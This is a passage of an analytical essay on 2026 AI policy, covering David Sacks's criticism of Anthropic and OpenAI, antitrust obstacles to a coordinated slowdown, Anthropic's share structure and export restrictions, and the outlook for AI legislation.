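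He also said the companies had commercial reasons to be cautious. A company whose model causes a serious cyberattack may have to pay enormous damages, and customers don't want a model that behaves unpredictably. He thought the companies were presenting ordinary business sense as a sacrifice and demanding their favourite regulations in return, which would look like "blackmail of the public." He said that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, was too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff to police Anthropic's competitors.

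Sacks would rely on product liability (lawsuits over harm) instead of government approval, according to Constantin (2026), *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

Giving Amodei and Altman influence over AI law raises a serious concern about democracy, because nobody elected them. They know more about their models than any official does, they can frighten the public with what they choose to reveal, and they would help write the rules that their competitors must follow. A company that sincerely wants safety could still end up with far too much influence over the law. Goldman (2026) raised a broader version of this concern in March, writing that a small number of executives and officials held too much power over the future of AI. The concern applies at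 least as well to Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk, who had lobbied the president in private.

Sacks is less convincing about how the companies could slow down. A company that stops alone falls behind, and two companies that agree to stop may break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. He told them to agree not to build superintelligence, but also mocked the idea that they needed an antitrust exemption. He could not promise that a prosecutor or a private plaintiff wouldn't take them to court. Still, if the two leaders are as far ahead as he believes, each could manage a short delay, and Anthropic's six-week delay supports him on that.

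In November Sacks called Amodei's new plan "regulatory capture," because large companies could absorb its costs and the many businesses building small custom models could not. But Amodei wants the law to cover only frontier companies. Anthropic's June proposal applied to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Most small businesses would be far below those levels. Sacks's objection could become stronger, because Anthropic wants to review the thresholds every year and eventually replace the computing threshold with one based on capability.

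A mandatory waiting period would slow Anthropic and OpenAI before anyone else, so it would be odd for them to want one if they cared only about their lead. However, it would also stop a competitor from suddenly overtaking them.

Anthropic's commercial interests are easier to see in the debate over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In July, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed a letter supporting such models, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei denied that he wanted to ban them and called the less capable ones "a public good." Anthropic has a real safety argument, since a developer can't take back a model once people have downloaded it, but it also earns its money from closed models.

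### What might protect a company's independence

Money from private customers helped Anthropic most. Government agencies provide less than 1% of its revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*. But private revenue protects a company only against the loss of government business. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer to make sure it complied. The department later lifted the restrictions.

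Officials had a plausible security reason for the restrictions, and there is no public proof that they were punishing Anthropic. But the dispute became personal. Fortune (2026) reports that unnamed officials told reporters Amodei had not been available when the White House called, which Anthropic denied. Anthropic warned investors that the government could impose similar measures again.

Voting control protects a company's leaders from shareholders who would rather avoid conflict. Most of Anthropic's new shareholders have little say. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that a trust, whose members cannot directly hold the company's stock, elects most of the board. The seven founders control 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, as long as at least three of them remain involved. Anthropic warned in its filing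 that shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

On the day of the listing, Amodei said, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure." The share structure makes it easier for the company to resist business pressure. It helps less against political pressure, because officials can still threaten the company's licences and customers, and they need to persuade only a few people. Founder control also preserves whatever the founder believes, including Zuckerberg's opposition to a regulator.

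Joint action makes it harder for officials to single out one company. The employees' letter in July and the proposals in November both worked this way. But signing a letter carries little risk, and none of Anthropic's main competitors joined it in refusing the Pentagon's clause. An agreement on how fast to develop AI would go further, and companies would need the government's help to make one. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support." A plan to slow AI development would therefore make the companies more dependent on the administration.

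Employees have some power because they are hard to replace. After Google made its deal for classified military work, staff at DeepMind voted to form a union. Amodei also tries to influence other companies by asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says competitors often become more interested in those practices as a result. thezvi suspects that some recruits name a safety practice mainly to fit in.

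A law could protect companies more reliably than any of these. If every developer had to test its models and withhold dangerous ones, officials would find it harder to treat one company's caution as disloyalty. But the same law could also give the administration a new way to punish a company, because an official with the power to block unsafe models could use it against a chief executive he disliked. A right of appeal would help, though Anthropic's two lawsuits show how differently judges can treat the same evidence when the government cites national security.

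Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and some Republicans may support rules for AI, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). But Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. A bill would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to become law, and his appointees would probably run the agency that enforced it.
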